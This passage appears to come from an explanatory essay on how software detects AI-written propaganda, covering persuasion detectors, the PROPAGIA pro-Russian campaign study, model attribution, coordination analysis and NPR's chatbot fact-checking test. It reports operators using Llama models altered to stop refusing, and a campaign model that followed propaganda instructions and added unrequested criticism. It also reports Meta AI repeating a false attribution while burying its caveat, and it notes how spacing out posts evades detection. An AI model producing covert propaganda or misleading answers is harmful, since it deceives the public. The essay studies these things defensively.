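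The detectors' lower scores on the subtle versions are unlikely to be mostly due to the rewriting having removed the persuasion. If it had, the detectors would have been right to let those texts pass. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English AI texts, and both agreed that about 98% were persuasive in the way the prompt had requested. The subtle versions used "might" more often, and used plain statements more often than exclamations or rhetorical questions, so the detectors had probably been relying on an emphatic tone.

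On the arguments from r/ChangeMyView, none of the four detectors scored meaningfully above 0.67, the score for calling everything persuasive. These detectors are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the test also shows that a persuasion detector could tell a reader little about propaganda. A detector that flagged the tenants' leader's signed op-ed would be correct, because she is openly trying to persuade.

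### Many texts

Investigators have more evidence when they can examine a campaign's whole output. For *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites belonged to a pro-Russian operation that the French government agency VIGINUM and the security researchers at Insikt Group exposed in 2025. The collection, named PROPAGIA, covers the year to 1 December 2025. For comparison, the researchers used 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the Ouest-France newspaper group.

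The researchers used a language model to search the articles for traces of instructions, and found that careless operators had left some on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the text included comments about the writing model's task, such as a note that the source article didn't mention President Macron. Another 81, mostly on one site, included an identity for the writing model, typically that of an expert with over 30 years of experience. A further 42 contained stray English, including the hybrid "Toutef however".

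One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, ended with the model's ten-point checklist of how it had followed its instructions. The instructions included condemning Macron and Zelensky, speaking well of Putin and not mentioning other media. According to the model's notes, the source article contained nothing about the French economy, but the model had added some economic criticism anyway.

The checklist is the best evidence of purpose that any of these methods has produced, because it shows what someone asked the model to do. It resembles the intent disclosure that halved a chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, except that the propagandists published it by accident. It is the model's summary of its instructions and may not be exact, but a model rewriting a story about Epstein is unlikely to add praise for Putin without being told to. The checklist doesn't identify who gave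 the instructions, and the full list appeared in only one article.

The rest of the collection fits the checklist. On average, 11% of the sentences in a campaign article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, as expected if the model was instructed to leave out other media. The campaign's articles also used more subjective language and became more negative toward the end. But these comparisons can't separate the effects of AI and propaganda, because the two sets differ in both. A human columnist with a grudge might also quote few people and end negatively.

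Someone who reads a single article will probably see no traces like these, because only 238 articles, 9% of the collection, were flagged. If leaks were spread randomly across the articles, someone who read 30 would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. But leaks clustered on certain sites, which is partly why 34 sites had none. The counts are approximate, since the researchers didn't check their leak-finding model against human judgements. As Icard and colleagues point out, the absence of a leak doesn't show that a person wrote the article.

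Repeated wording shows up only when texts are compared. About 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. Newspapers evidently reuse text too, so repetition alone doesn't prove manipulation. A careful operator can also avoid repetition by rewriting its sources, as DC Weekly began to do. heise online's *AI swarm attacks* reports researchers' warning that coordinated AI personas, each with its own identity and memory, are replacing bots that copy and paste.

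### Which model wrote it?

Insikt Group had concluded that the operators used models from Meta's Llama 3 family, probably including versions that someone had altered so that they no longer refused requests. Icard and colleagues tested this with a method called RAIDAR. The idea is that when a language model rewrites a text, it changes less if the text is already close to what it would have written. The researchers had seven models rewrite the articles and measured how similar each result was to the original:

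similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If a Llama model had written the campaign's articles, the Llama models should have changed them less than they changed the newspaper articles. All three did, but so did Mistral and Zephyr, a model based on Mistral. The difference was largest for Mistral, which nobody had suspected of writing the articles. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the campaign's articles more than the newspaper articles.

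The test therefore only weakly supports the Llama theory. The operators may have used Mistral as well, as the researchers suggest, or the campaign's style may give some models less to change. Repeating the test on French propaganda written by people would help distinguish these explanations.

This method also needs many texts. Judging from the reported statistics, the two sets of articles differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations, averaged over the seven models. With a difference that small, the method would be about as useful for judging one article as the Georgetown participants' judgement. Averaged over 5,000 articles, the difference is far too large to be luck. The best single model would do somewhat better, but each model the researchers tried took an average of 95.5 hours of graphics-processor time.

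All of this work also began with a list of sites that investigators had already exposed. It shows how software can help explain a known campaign, but finding an unknown one is harder.

### Many accounts

To find an unknown campaign on social media, software has to search a stream of mostly genuine posts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) describes a method that starts with a detector for single messages and then combines its results by time, user and topic. The method builds on a finding in *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) that an unreliable detector can still reveal a campaign that spreads a lot of artificial content at once.

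For example, suppose a detector catches 70% of AI posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In an ordinary hour with 1,000 human posts, it will flag about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. The table shows what happens when a campaign adds its own posts.

| AI posts added in the hour | Expected flags | Standard deviations above normal | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 0.7 | 7% |
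| 40 | 128 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 100 | 170 | 7.4 | 41% |

With 100 extra posts, the software can clearly detect that a campaign is under way, even though most of the posts it flags are still human. A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove 100 genuine posts along with 70 from the campaign.

Sorting the posts by topic helps. If only 100 of the hour's human posts were about electricity, the detector would normally flag about ten of them, with a standard deviation of three. Posts from forty invented nurses would add 28 flags, more than nine standard deviations above normal. But if those forty posts appeared one a day for forty days, the extra flags would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Grouping posts by user could still catch them if the same accounts kept returning.

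Sorting also creates more chances for a false alarm. Among 1,000 combinations of hour and topic, at least one will probably be three standard deviations above normal by chance. The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, and they may not be. If a union sends its members a formulaic template and thirty of them post it on the same evening, a detector that wrongly flags one copy as AI-written will probably flag all thirty.

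Grimme's team tested the method by generating messages with GPT and inserting them into real streams of posts. The best detector they tried was RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train to classify text. The method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. When the researchers applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it indicated growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

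### Results without an answer key

The first of those results is much better supported than the second. The team knew which messages it had inserted into the test streams, so it could check the method's results, but nobody knows who wrote the election posts. A rise in flagged posts may mean that AI use was growing, or that people had started posting about subjects on which the detector is less accurate. The detector might also have missed an operator who used a different model from the one in the tests.

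Suvanto and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they looked for undisclosed AI use in the British and Swedish parliaments. They trained a detector on texts from before 2022 and on AI-generated versions of them, then applied it to newer texts. Texts from 2021 and most of 2022 served as a check, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet and almost anything the detector flagged had to be a false alarm. They found that undisclosed AI use rose steadily in both parliaments from 2022 on.

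Old texts solve only half the problem, because they give the false-alarm rate but not the hit rate. If f is the false-alarm rate, h the hit rate and q the share of new texts that the detector flags, the true share of AI texts is:

p = (q − f) ÷ (h − f)

Suppose a detector flags 3% of old posts and 5% of new ones. If it catches 90% of AI posts, then AI wrote 2.3% of the new posts. If it catches only half, AI wrote 4.3%. But if its false-alarm rate on human posts has risen from 3% to 5%, perhaps because people have picked up words that chatbots use often, the true share could be zero. A rising trend is usually more reliable than any single percentage, but only if the detector's error rates have stayed the same.

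### Coordination without AI

Software can also look for coordination without determining who wrote the posts. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) argue in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* that centrally run campaigns leave detectable patterns because of how they manage the people they pay. Someone hired to support a policy has less reason than a sincere supporter to write something original or to post outside working hours. These patterns may expose a troll farm that would pass a Botometer check. They may become less common as campaigns use AI personas, which can write original posts at any hour.

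But honest people coordinate too. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, notes that detection programs often look for groups of accounts that repeatedly share similar content at the same time, which doesn't prove an intention to manipulate. Fans promoting a new album can produce much the same pattern. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* identifies manipulation by coordinated deception about who is taking part and how they are organised, whether or not they use AI. By that standard, union members who say they are union members aren't manipulating anyone, however closely their posts match. An investigator applying the standard has to find out who the account holders are, since the timing of their posts can only suggest whom to investigate.

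### Asking a chatbot whether it's true

Readers can't run these programs on a platform's data, but they can ask a chatbot about a claim. In mid-July 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how well this works. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

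The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they completely failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%, meaning that every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. That leaves about 33 chatbot answers that were partly right and partly wrong.

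The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories, but did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed. Google objected that many of the supposed failures included useful context and that the questions were rare.

The chatbots' lead over search engines is less certain than it looks. One of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian, and none of the chatbots were Russian. If Yandex had accounted for ten of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed only 9% of the time. The researchers also used only 15 stories, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result.

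A bigger limitation is that every story was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have had a perfect score. To measure whether chatbots can tell true stories from false ones, the researchers would also have needed to ask about surprising events that really happened. The results are still encouraging about these particular falsehoods, especially since a year earlier Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) had reported NewsGuard's finding that chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

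The test measured judgements of truth, but some answers also addressed a claim's purpose. Gemini attributed the monastery story to a Russian disinformation campaign, and ChatGPT traced the numbers for a Taiwanese petition to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. The chatbots had web access, so they could draw on work published by journalists and fact-checkers, which isn't always available. In research by Morgan Wack and others that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others.

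A chatbot can also repeat a false attribution. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, and the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

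### Matching the tool to the judgement

| What the software examines | Origin | Truth | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, for signs of AI | Yes, best with longer texts | No | No |
| One text, for signs of persuasion | No | No | Only whether it argues for something, and subtle cases often escape |
| Many texts from one campaign | Yes, for the campaign as a whole | No | Yes, if instructions leak |
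| Posts, accounts and timing together | For groups of posts more than for single ones | No | Suggests coordination, but not why |
| Published reports, through a chatbot | No | Often, if reliable reports exist | Only what others have already found out |

In the example of the forty nurses, a chatbot could help the council member check the $22 figure against published prices, but it would probably find nothing about who was behind the posts, because nobody would have investigated them yet. The town's online group might be able to see that forty accounts had joined in the same week. Outside researchers often can't see even that because, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, platforms such as Meta and Reddit limit their access to the data.
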